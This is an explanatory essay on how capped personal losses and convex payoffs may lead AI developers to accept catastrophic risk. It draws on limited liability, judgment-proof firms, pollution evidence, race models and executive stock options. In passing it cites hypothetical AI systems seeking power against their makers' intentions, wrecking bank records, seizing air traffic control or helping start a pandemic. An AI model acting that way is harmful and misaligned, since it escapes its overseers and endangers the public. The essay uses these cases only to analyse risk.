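# Convex payoffs and capped personal losses in high-stakes AI bets

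## The bet and the limits on what its maker can lose

A developer believes that a project could bring him vast wealth and influence but might also kill everyone on Earth, himself included. His possible gains are almost unlimited, but he can lose only his fortune and his life, and the rest of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the bet. Economists and writers on catastrophic risk have argued that this asymmetry can make it rational for him to go ahead at odds that society as a whole would refuse. They draw on corporate finance, where *limited liability* (the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its remaining debts or damages) raises the same worry on a smaller scale. They also use the idea of an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

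Much of the recent discussion concerns artificial intelligence, because some of the people building it have publicly estimated the odds of disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported his accusation alongside estimates from people still in the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Anthropic was then weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The percentages are guesses, and inside a laboratory "10%" can simply mean "deeply uncertain".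 But anyone who sincerely believes such an estimate and keeps building AI has taken the bet, whatever the true odds are.

### Why a wider spread favours someone with a capped loss

A *payoff* is what a person gains or loses in a particular outcome. The *expected value* of a bet is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Someone who would rather have $40 for certain is *risk-averse* (the dollar amounts come from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*). Economists usually explain this preference by supposing that each further dollar adds less to a person's wellbeing, or *utility*, than the one before. *Expected utility* is calculated like expected value, but with utility in place of dollars, and in the standard theory a rational person picks the bet with the highest expected utility.

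A payoff is *convex* when it rises more steeply in good outcomes than it falls in bad ones, so that a wider spread of outcomes raises its average. The standard example is a *call option*, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. The holder gains the difference if the asset rises above that price and lets the option lapse if it falls below, so how far it falls doesn't matter to him.

Suppose a developer puts $10 million into a company and keeps all of its profit, while limited liability shields the rest of what he owns. The company can pursue either of two projects. Each succeeds or fails at even odds, and outsiders absorb whatever a failure costs beyond his $10 million. In millions of dollars:

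| Project | Success | Failure | Average, all parties | Average, developer | Average, outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | +20 | −20 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Wide spread | +200 | −200 | 0 | +95 | −95 |

Neither project creates any net value on average. The developer's average gain still rises from $5 million to $95 million as the spread of outcomes widens, and all of the increase comes from the outsiders who would bear the losses if the project failed. If he had to cover the whole loss himself, the wide project would offer him no extra gain on average, and any risk aversion would lead him to reject it.

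Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, call the developer's position "optionality" and write down the pay of someone who holds it. Leaving out their time subscripts, he receives in each period

$$s\,q\,\max(x-K,\;0)$$

where $x$ is the profit on each unit, $K$ a hurdle that the profit has to clear, $q$ the size of the position and $s$ his share. This is a call option with $K$ as the fixed price. The payments stop if accumulated results drop below a floor, but he returns nothing. Corporate managers are one of their examples, since a manager collects a bonus in a good year and pays no negative bonus in a bad one.

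Unlike an even-odds example, their analysis also shows that if others judge this person only by his past results, he does best with a project that earns steadily and carries a rare, enormous loss, because his record will look excellent until the loss occurs. A risk of extinction is the limiting case, because no developer's record can ever include an extinction.

### Four bad outcomes

"The project goes badly" can mean at least four things, and the developer's share of the loss differs in each.

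| Outcome | What the developer loses | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails | His stake in it | Other investors' stakes; debts that the company cannot repay |
| He is personally ruined | His savings, his standing, perhaps his liberty | Whatever he owes beyond what he has |
| Many others die and he survives | At most the same things | Their lives, and damages too large for anyone to pay |
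| Everyone dies | His life and all he would have enjoyed in it | Their lives, and any future that would have followed |

Investment theory ordinarily deals with company failure. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the standard models of technology races assume that a failed investor loses only the cost of the investment. A developer can be personally ruined if the law holds him liable beyond that, for instance because he guaranteed the company's debts or committed a crime. Even then, he cannot pay more than he owns. Economists call someone *judgment-proof* when he has too few assets to pay for the harm he might cause, so the threat of damages deters him less.

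The law can do the most about disasters short of extinction. *The Big Whine*, an opinion column in The National Memo, imagines an AI system that destroys a bank's records beyond repair, or one that takes over air traffic control and tells planes at random when to land. It predicts that lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible and that its top executives might face criminal charges. Those consequences are a real deterrent, but bankruptcy also limits how much the company can lose, and the remaining victims go unpaid.

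Extinction differs from all of these in kind. In Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, the welfare of society over time is

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u$ turns it into utility, $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers $c_t$ temporarily, but extinction sets $S_t$ to 0 permanently, which removes all later utility from the sum.

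The comparison with a call option fits the financial outcomes well but fits extinction rather badly. The holder of a lapsed option can walk away, while a developer who causes extinction loses everything he has, including his life. His loss is capped only in the sense that his is one of some eight billion lives lost. The fact that founders can walk away from a bankrupt company therefore isn't enough to show that they will gamble with extinction. That conclusion also requires premise 3 below.

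### The argument in five premises

1. The developer's reward is convex: it grows very large in the best outcomes, and it does not fall correspondingly far in the worst.
2. His personal loss has a ceiling, namely his fortune, his liberty and his life.
3. He values the reward enough to risk that loss.
4. Most of the harm in the worst outcomes falls on other people.
5. Nothing else, whether law, contract, conscience or fear for his reputation, makes him count that harm as his own.

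Therefore he can rationally accept a probability of catastrophe that society would refuse.

Premise 3 has a simple form for the case of extinction. Let $G$ be what he gains in utility if the project succeeds, $L$ what he loses if everyone dies, and $p$ the probability that everyone dies. If those are the only two outcomes, he goes ahead when $(1-p)G > pL$, that is, when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If dying would be nine times as bad for him as success would be good, he accepts any risk below 10%. The formula holds for any finite $L$, however large.

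The main objection is that he would die too, so his wish to survive should restrain him even if he cares nothing for anyone else.

Taleb and Sandis inadvertently show how strong this objection is. They consider the best risk-management rule ever devised to be the one in Hammurabi's code, some 3,800 years old, which put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. A developer whose product kills everyone dies too, so he already faces that penalty. But Taleb and Sandis also want exposure to loss to filter out people who take bad risks, as when bad drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others, and this can't work if the first failure kills everyone.

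The argument is about someone who knows the odds and goes ahead anyway. But many people have died of their own inventions through error. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded. It gives more weight to optimism, habituation to risk and half-held belief than to calculated self-interest, and calls the purely game-theoretic account of AI developers somewhat overdone. If that is right, a developer with perfectly good incentives might still take the bet because he has the odds wrong.

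### A convex payoff in the hands of a risk-averse person

Premises 1 and 3 are easy to confuse because both involve a curve. The curve in premise 1 shows how the developer's fortune depends on the project's results. It bends upwards, which makes a wider spread of results attractive to him. The curve behind premise 3 shows how his utility depends on his fortune. If he is risk-averse, it bends downwards, which makes a wider spread unattractive. His choice depends on both curves together.

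Risk aversion can exactly offset a gamble's higher average payoff. Someone with logarithmic utility values every tenfold increase in wealth equally, so he is indifferent between having $10 million for certain and an even chance of having $1 million or $100 million. The gamble averages $50.5 million, about five times the sure sum, but the step from $1 million to $10 million is worth as much to him as the step from $10 million to $100 million.

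Economists measure this downward bend by a number, γ. At γ = 0 every dollar counts the same, γ = 1 is logarithmic utility, and for other values the usual formula is $u(c) = c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Return to the developer with the two projects, and suppose that he owns $1 million besides the $10 million he has put in. After the narrow project he has either $31 million or $1 million; after the wide one, $211 million or $1 million. The sure fortune that he would find exactly as good as each bet is then, in millions:

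| Risk aversion | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 16 | 106 |
| γ = 1 | 5.6 | 14.5 |
| γ = 2 | 1.94 | 1.99 |

He starts with $11 million, so he should take any bet worth more than that to him. With γ = 0 he takes both projects. With γ = 1 he turns down the narrow project but takes the wide one, because the convex payoff outweighs his caution. With γ = 2 he refuses both, and a larger prize would not change his mind. His utility is then $-1/c$, which cannot rise above zero (economists call this *bounded utility*), so even an infinite fortune on success would make the bet worth no more than $2 million to him. Because his loss is capped, a wider spread still raises the value of the gamble, but only very slightly.

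A convex payoff in dollars does not establish that anyone will gamble. Whether they will depends on γ and on whether γ applies to the prize. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, can think of two reasons for building something that might wipe out one's own species: somebody else will build it otherwise, and "if it doesn't kill you, it'll make you immortal". Extra years of life add to utility differently from extra spending within a year, and a person who already has enough money may still want more years.

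### The harm to others, and why rivals make it easier to ignore

Premise 4 describes an ordinary economic externality. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares deploying an AI system that may seek power against its makers' intentions to emitting carbon. The decision can be rational for the person making it and very bad in expectation for society, because the harm to society doesn't enter his incentives. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. He thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. He values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career, so a 1% risk to that future matters less to him than a tenth of his career. Calling off the project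 would hurt his career far more than that, so he deploys. This can happen even if his reward isn't convex, as long as his concern for everyone else is finite and stopping would hurt him personally.

The bet may also benefit other people, though, so harm to them does not by itself make society's judgement differ from his. When everyone's $G$ and $L$ are added up, society's threshold is lower than his only if other people stand to lose more, relative to what they stand to gain, than he does. The argument therefore needs a claim like Leigh's, that firms and states capture much of the upside of frontier technologies and bear only a fraction of the downside. That is plausible for a technology whose profits go to a few owners, but less so for one that would cheaply cure everyone's diseases.

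Premise 5 gets unexpected help from competition. Suppose, to strip Tan's model down to one decision, that a rival will deploy the technology if the developer does not, and that the chance of ruin is $p$ either way. Ruin costs each of them $D$, the prize is $V$, deployment costs $I$, and whoever comes second gets nothing. Going first is worth $(1-p)V - pD - I$ to the developer. Letting the rival go first is worth $-pD$. The difference is

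$$(1-p)V - I$$

and $D$ has dropped out of it. The developer counts his own death in full and it has no effect on his choice, because he faces it whatever he does. Tan uses the name "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy although the project has a negative value for them once they allow for the risk, and shows that the region widens as $D$ grows. The result leans heavily on the assumption that waiting does not make anyone safer. If a delay would lower $p$, or if the rival would also wait, $D$ comes back into the comparison. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race has started and a large enough shared cost can sustain restraint on both sides.

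How much a competitor minds losing matters too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor's score is his capability minus his spending on safety and the highest score wins. A disaster sets everyone's payoff to zero. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between competitors. At $e = 1$, a competitor regards a rival's safe victory as no better than his own death, so the survival objection has very little force.

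In one model of a technology race, the five premises could matter even if they were true only of the most reckless developer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose unsafe activity threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, however differently they value the prize, and whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further entrants reduce the recklessness.

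## How limited liability makes a losing gamble worth taking

The developer in the earlier example preferred the wider spread of outcomes because outsiders bore any losses beyond the most he could lose. In an ordinary company, lenders are the first outsiders to bear such losses, and in the 1970s economists worked out how owners might gain at lenders' expense.

### Shares as a call option

Suppose a company has borrowed a fixed sum. When the debt falls due, its owners can repay it and keep whatever the company's assets are worth beyond that. If the assets are worth less than the debt, limited liability lets them hand the company to the lenders and walk away. With assets worth $A$ and a debt of $D$, the owners end up with

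$$\max(A-D,\;0)$$

and the lenders with $A$ or $D$, whichever is smaller. The owners' side is a call option on the assets, with the debt as the fixed price. Robert Merton built a theory of corporate debt on this equivalence in 1974, and economists still use it to estimate how likely a company is to default. Dan Galai and Ronald Masulis took the idea further in 1976. An option gains value when the asset behind it becomes more volatile, so a company that takes on more risk without becoming more valuable overall makes its shareholders richer and its lenders poorer.

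In the same year, Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that owners who had borrowed would have a reason to swap safe investments for risky ones, even at some cost to the company as a whole. This is called *risk-shifting*, which means choosing a riskier course because one keeps the gains while others bear part of the losses.

Suppose a company has assets of 100 and debts of 80. It can carry on as it is, or stake everything on a project that leaves it with assets of either 150 or 20, at even odds.

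| | Company | Owners | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Gamble succeeds | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Gamble fails | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gamble, on average | 85 | 35 | 50 |

On average, the gamble destroys 15 of value, but the owners gain 15 because the lenders lose 30. Owners who care only about their average payoff will take it. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies nearly fit that description. A founder might refuse the gamble. If he had logarithmic utility and owned nothing outside the company, he would refuse any chance of ending up with zero.

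Jensen and Meckling also recognised that lenders can anticipate the gamble. A lender who expects it will pay only 50 for a promise of 80. The owners then raise 30 less at the start and gain 15 later, so they finish 15 worse off, which is all the value the gamble destroys. Before they borrow, the owners would therefore like to be able to promise to stick to the safe plan. They can do this partly through *covenants*, terms in a loan contract that restrict what the borrower may do or how weak its finances may become.

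### When the owners have almost nothing left

The gamble's appeal to the owners depends on how much they still have in the company. In the table, the assets stay at 100 and the possible outcomes at 150 and 20, while the debts vary. For each level of debt, the table gives the lowest chance of success at which the owners would still gamble, and what the company would be worth on average at that chance.

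| Debts | Owners' stake if they play safe | Lowest chance of success they accept | Average value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 62% | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 55% | 91 |
| 80 | 20 | 29% | 57 |
| 99 | 1 | 2% | 23 |

Owners without debts refuse any gamble that lowers the company's average value. With debts of 99, they accept a gamble with a 98% chance of failure, even though it cuts that average value by more than three quarters. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. The owners of a nearly insolvent company would get almost nothing by playing safe, but they keep the proceeds if a long shot succeeds.

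All four sets of owners have the same limited liability, but it makes no difference to those whose company has no debts, because they still have 20 if the gamble fails. Limited liability matters only when a loss can exceed what the owners have in the company. An accident can cause a loss that large even if the company has no debts.

### Victims who cannot charge for the risk

A lender who dislikes a company's plans can raise the interest rate or refuse the loan. Someone who lives next to a chemical plant can't bargain this way, because he never made a deal with the company. The law instead lets him sue for damages, and the threat of having to pay is supposed to make the company careful.

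Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens to this threat when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Let $x$ be the cost of the care it takes, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident, $h$ the harm and $y$ its assets. Society does best when the company chooses $x$ to minimise

$$x+p(x)\,h$$

but the company cannot pay more than it has, so if it cares only about averages it minimises

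$$x+p(x)\,y$$

A company undervalues the benefit of being careful whenever its assets $y$ are smaller than the harm $h$ it could cause. Shavell shows that care falls as assets fall, and that a company with few enough assets takes no care.

Suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000, the company has assets of 100, and precautions costing 5 would cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The precautions would save society 10 on average, so they are worth buying, but the company doesn't buy them because it can lose at most 100 and would save only 1 on average. They would pay for themselves only if the company had assets of at least 500.

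That calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Precautions therefore remove its liability, whereas under strict liability they only halve the chance of having to pay. In the example, they save the company 2% of its assets under a negligence rule, so it buys them once its assets reach 250. Shavell concludes that judgment-proof companies skimp less on care under a negligence rule than under strict liability.

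But negligence works less well for deciding whether to run the activity at all. Suppose the plant earns 12, while the precautions and the accidents still expected with them cost 15 in total, so society would be better off without the plant. A company with assets of 300 takes the precautions, owes nothing if an accident happens, and makes a profit of 7. Under strict liability, a company with assets of 1,000 would have to count the full 15 and would not build the plant. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The distinction also applies to AI, where people disagree about both how carefully a company should build a dangerous system and whether it should build one.

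Liability insurance could make the company take more of the harm into account, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 bought full coverage against a possible $100,000 liability, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. But insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

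### What factories did when their owners' liability shrank

Companies often run plants through subsidiaries, separate companies whose shares the parent company owns. Limited liability protects the parent as it protects any other shareholder, so if a subsidiary poisons the ground and then goes bankrupt, the parent doesn't ordinarily have to pay for the clean-up.

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, complicated this by making the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay to clean them up. The bills can easily bankrupt a subsidiary. Clean-ups of the worst sites have averaged $43 million each, and the one at Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, took 21 years and cost $400 million. Bankruptcy offered a way out, because for years American courts treated the duty to clean up as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Environmental Liabilities,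 Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an "operator". Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

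The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions that had been strict and changed much less in the others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how limited liability affects pollution. Their data cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared how pollution changed at plants in the two groups of regions, controlling for whatever happened to each parent company and each chemical in a given year.

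In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others, and by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. In Shavell's terms, the companies took less care but did not increase their activity. Their plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to production processes, such as modifying equipment, without producing more or employing more people.

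Plants in the same regions that had no parent company, and so gained nothing from the ruling, did not pollute more. This suggests that the increase was not caused by something else happening there at the same time, such as a local boom or a loss of interest in the environment. The increase also came from subsidiaries with poor records of paying their bills, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter, and from companies whose executives gained most when the share price became more volatile. Akey and Appel urge caution about these last comparisons because the groups differed in other ways.

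Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the oral arguments in the case, shares in more exposed parent companies rose by about 1% relative to shares in less exposed ones, though there was no similar rise when the Court announced its decision. The proportion of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%, but there was no clear increase in the number going out of business.

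The pollution percentages are rough and don't convert neatly into extra tons of waste, because Akey and Appel use a logarithmic measure and nearly 85% of their records show no ground releases. The evidence still supports the judgment-proof model well. The 5–9% effect is modest, but the change in the law was also modest, because a subsidiary could still lose its own assets and other rules on toxic waste stayed in force.

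### Distressed companies that played safe

The evidence on lenders is much more mixed. Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, looked for risk-shifting among 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. Gambles are easy to recognise in this industry because exploratory wells, which search for a new field or reservoir, are riskier than development wells, which tap a known one. In his sample, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, against 4.3% of development wells. Exploration also produces results within months, and in 13% of the yearly company records, the reserves a company found were worth ten times what it had spent looking for them. A find that large could save a failing company in time, so owners should be at least as likely to gamble for resurrection here as in any other industry.

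The companies did the reverse, putting a smaller share of their investment into exploration when they were heavily indebted or close to bankruptcy. The share averaged 32%. It was lower by about a fifth of that average in the most indebted quarter of the sample, and by about a quarter of that average in the year before a bankruptcy, although the bankruptcy figure is based on only 16 cases.

Companies that plan to play safe might borrow more, which would produce the same pattern even if distress had no effect. Gilje therefore studied the price collapses of 1998 and 2008, which hit companies differently depending on how much oil and how much gas they held. He compared companies that had been about equally indebted beforehand. The probability of default, estimated with Merton's option model, rose from 3% to 44% among those hit hardest and from 4% to 18% among the others. The hardest-hit companies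 then cut exploration's share of their investment by more than the others did, and the difference equaled three quarters of the average company's share. Total investment was similar in the two groups, so the hardest-hit companies weren't just running out of money to invest.

Assaf Eisdorfer had come to the opposite conclusion in 2008. Companies normally have a reason to delay investing when the future is uncertain, since they may soon know more. Eisdorfer found that distressed companies invest more when volatility rises, as one would expect if their owners wanted the volatility itself. His evidence is less direct than Gilje's, because he infers the motive from how much companies invest, while Gilje can see which kind of project they chose. Other work tends to support Gilje. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan found no unusually risky investments in a study of 31 distressed companies, and Gormley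 and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies facing a sudden increase in potential liabilities bought other businesses to diversify. As late as the 2010s, *In the Path of the Storm*, another paper on distressed firms, described evidence of risk-shifting by industrial companies as elusive, with only a few recent exceptions.

Jensen and Meckling's basic model covers a single round of borrowing and investing, but they pointed out that an owner who expects to borrow again has a reputation to protect. If lenders learn that he gambles with their money, they will charge him more next time, which increases what Jensen and Meckling call "the benefits associated with 'sainthood'". Managers may also avoid a gamble that shareholders would welcome, because a spectacular failure would damage their own reputations.

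Gilje's results fit this explanation. The companies that cut exploration most had debts that fell due soon, relied heavily on banks, or had strict covenants. None of the contracts he examined limited exploration directly. But a company that must keep its finances above a certain level can breach the contract by drilling a few dry wells, and the bank then has a say in what it does next. Companies were not randomly assigned these kinds of debt, so some that had them may have been cautious for other reasons.

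Future profits can restrain owners even if no lender is watching. Go back to the company with assets of 100 and debts of 80, and suppose that, as long as it survives, its owners can also expect future profits worth $F$, which they would lose in a bankruptcy. Playing safe is now worth $20+F$ to them and the gamble is worth $\tfrac12(70+F)$. They gamble only if

$$F<30$$

A company with good enough prospects will therefore turn down a bet that would be worth taking based on its balance sheet alone. Economists call the value of those prospects its *franchise value*.

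These restraints do much less to protect bystanders, whose losses are the ones that matter for the argument about catastrophic technology. A bank sets covenants to protect its own loan, and people downstream of a plant have no contract to protect them. A company can neglect their safety for decades and keep an excellent reputation with its lenders. This may be why the evidence that companies are careless with strangers' losses is stronger than the evidence that they gamble with lenders' money. However, the studies cover different industries and kinds of risk, so the comparison is only suggestive.

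### A rich company and a disaster it could not pay for

Anthropic, whose planned share offering could value it at $2 trillion, is in a very different position from a company with assets of 100 and debts of 99. When an AI company's debts are well below its value, its owners bear almost all of an ordinary loss. Such a company belongs in the top row of the table on debts, and gambling for resurrection cannot explain why it would take a reckless bet. The idea better fits a struggling competitor that will run out of money unless its next system is a major success. One such competitor could still put everyone at risk if the danger depends on the most reckless company, as it does in Polborn's model of technology races.

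A company worth $2 trillion can still be judgment-proof. Suppose its AI system helps someone start a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The damages come to $200 trillion, a hundred times what the company is worth. A precaution that lowered the probability of this pandemic by one percentage point would save the world $2 trillion on average, but it would be worth only $20 billion to the owners.

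Self-interested owners would therefore spend up to $20 billion on that precaution, which would buy a lot of safety research. They would reject a precaution that costs between $20 billion and $2 trillion, and a long pause in development might well fall in that range. So whether being judgment-proof distorts an AI company's decisions depends on what the necessary precautions cost. The company's own value gives it enough reason to test carefully if testing is all that safety requires, but may not give it enough reason to give up a lead over competitors.

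The owners would lose their $2 trillion in any case, but very little of it would reach the victims. Most of a young company's market value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and those expectations would collapse after the pandemic, before any court could award damages.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) likewise treats judgment-proofness and financial distress as separate problems. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that market forces add to the pressure of liability when accidents are small or involve a company's own product. He thinks market forces do least about catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction.

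Franchise value may not restrain an AI company in the usual way either. The calculation above assumed that the owners keep $F$ if they play safe. But investors value a leading AI company highly because they expect it to build very powerful systems, which may be the dangerous ones. If it declined to build them, much of $F$ would disappear. In the extreme case where all of it disappears, the safe plan is worth 20 to the owners and the gamble is still worth $\tfrac12(70+F)$, so a higher $F$ makes the gamble more attractive.

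## Whether option-heavy pay makes executives take more risk

Shareholders who own a little of many companies may welcome a gamble by one of them. The executives who run that company have reason to be more cautious, because their reputation, their next job and much of their savings depend on it. Boards have tried to make executives less cautious by paying them partly in *stock options*, which are call options on the company's own shares. Shue and Townsend (2017) report in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* that options made up about half of the pay of chief executives at America's largest companies by the end of the 1990s. Options still made up over a fifth after a change in accounting rules made them less attractive.

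Executives are the best-documented group of people with convex payoffs, because public companies disclose how they pay their chief executives and anyone can see how much the share price moves afterwards.

### Why an option can make its holder more cautious

A company usually sets the exercise price of an executive's option at the shares' market price on the day of the grant. An outside investor could sell the same option and would always welcome more volatility, because that raises its market value. The executive cannot sell his, so he remains exposed to changes in the share price.

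Suppose an executive has savings of $2 million, risk aversion of γ = 2, and options to buy shares at $50 that expire next month. He can approve a project that is equally likely to cut the share price by 20% or raise it by 30%. The table gives his position in three situations, with wealth in millions of dollars.

| Share price now | Options he holds | Wealth if he declines | Wealth if he approves | Sure sum as good to him as approving |
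|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 or 3.5 | 2.55 |
| $100 | 20,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 or 3.6 | 3.02 |
| $100 | 100,000 | 7.0 | 5.0 or 10.0 | 6.67 |

When the share price is $50, the executive's options pay nothing unless it rises, so he approves the project and would approve far worse ones. When the price is $100, he approves it only if he holds few options. If he holds 100,000, they are already worth $5 million, and he turns down a project that would raise the share price by 5% on average.

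In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds an option on the assets he controls and can change their riskiness at any time. As the assets' value approaches zero, the volatility he chooses rises without limit, much as the owners of a nearly insolvent company gamble to save it. But in some conditions he chooses less volatility than he would with his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce it further.

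Stephen Ross worked out the general rule in 2004, in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*. Let $x$ be the value of some shares that a company could give an executive, and $f(x)$ the value of the options it gives him instead. Economists measure how much a person with wealth $x$ dislikes small gambles by $A(x)=-u''(x)/u'(x)$, where $u$ is his utility. Replacing the shares with the options changes his dislike of gambles on $x$ by

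$$\big[A(f(x))-A(x)\big]+A(f(x))\,\big[f'(x)-1\big]-\frac{f''(x)}{f'(x)}$$

The first term reflects that the pay schedule may leave the executive richer or poorer, and poorer people usually dislike a gamble of a given size more. The middle term, which Ross called magnification, makes him more cautious wherever his pay changes by more than a dollar for each dollar change in $x$. Options often make pay this sensitive, because a company can grant options on several shares for the cost of one share. The last term is the effect of convexity, which makes him more willing to take risks wherever the schedule bends upwards.

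Ross concluded that no pay schedule, however convex, makes every risk-averse person bolder. At any point where pay $f(x)$ rises with $x$ but does not equal it, someone could be almost indifferent to risk when he has $x$ and extremely averse to it when he has $f(x)$. That person's greater aversion at $f(x)$ can outweigh any finite amount of convexity. Because the theorem covers every conceivable risk-averse person, it doesn't settle whether options make most actual executives bolder.

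### Vega and delta

Researchers measure the two opposing forces separately. *Vega* is the change in the value of an executive's stock and options when the volatility of the company's shares rises by one percentage point. *Delta* is the change in that value when the share price rises by 1%.

Shue and Townsend borrow an example from the economist Brian Hall, in which a company grants 28,128 ten-year options on $100 shares with an annual volatility of 32%. Under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price an option, the grant is worth $1 million and has a delta of about $16,000 and a vega of about $19,000. A million dollars' worth of ordinary shares has a delta of $10,000 and, as researchers usually calculate it, a vega of zero.

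Extra vega can only push an executive towards risk if his delta stays the same. But a board that grants more options raises both, so the overall effect could go either way. Most studies estimate the effect of vega alone, while Shue and Townsend estimate the effect of enlarging the whole grant.

### Riskier companies grant more options

Wayne Guay (1999) found that companies had more volatile share prices when their chief executives had higher vega. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2006) also looked at business decisions, using pay records of large American companies from 1992 to 2002. They found that companies whose chief executives had higher vega spent more on research and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more.

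These correlations don't establish that options cause risk-taking, because boards choose pay to suit the business. A drug company may grant many options because its research is risky and it doesn't want a timid chief executive. Coles and colleagues tried to separate the effect of pay on risk from the effect of risk on pay by estimating both together. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that Coles and colleagues had to assume that the riskiness of a company's surroundings does not affect which projects it chooses.

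Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang point out in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* that vega and volatility can move together even if no executive changes his behaviour, because volatility is an input to the formula for vega. Some studies also link option pay to less risk-taking. Katharina Lewellen found that managers rewarded with options reduced volatility and debt, and Yixin Liu and David Mauer found that companies with higher vega held more cash.

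### What happened when the rules changed

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect when something outside the company's control changes either its executives' pay or the risks they face.

In the mid-1990s, court rulings in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, made hostile takeovers harder. Executives who had worried that a buyer would replace them if the company underperformed now had more freedom to play safe. Angie Low (2009) found that the affected companies' risk fell by 6% on average, with the fall concentrated among those whose chief executives had low vega. High vega therefore seems to have kept other executives from reducing risk. Boards apparently drew the same conclusion, because they made pay more convex afterwards.

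The most studied change was an accounting rule. Until 2005, American companies could value a stock option at the gap between the share price and the option's fixed price. For ordinary options that gap was zero on the day of the grant, so companies could report no cost. A new standard, FAS 123R, then made them report what the options were worth. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points after the change. The companies that faced the largest new charges cut options most, whether or not they supposedly needed bold executives.

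Companies made up the difference with bonuses, restricted stock (shares that an executive must hold for some time) and long-term incentive awards. Vega fell significantly and delta changed much less, so this was close to an ideal test of whether convexity drives risk-taking. If it does, the companies should have become safer. Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in the companies' investments, debts or share volatility.

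That result counts against the convexity argument, but the experiment had flaws. Companies expected the change, and Gormley and colleagues note that more than a hundred had started to report the cost of options voluntarily by 2002. The change also applied to all public companies at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. And some of the pay that replaced options was convex too. According to Shue and Townsend, nearly 40% of share awards depended on performance by 2008, and an award that pays nothing below a target and increasing amounts above it works much like an option.

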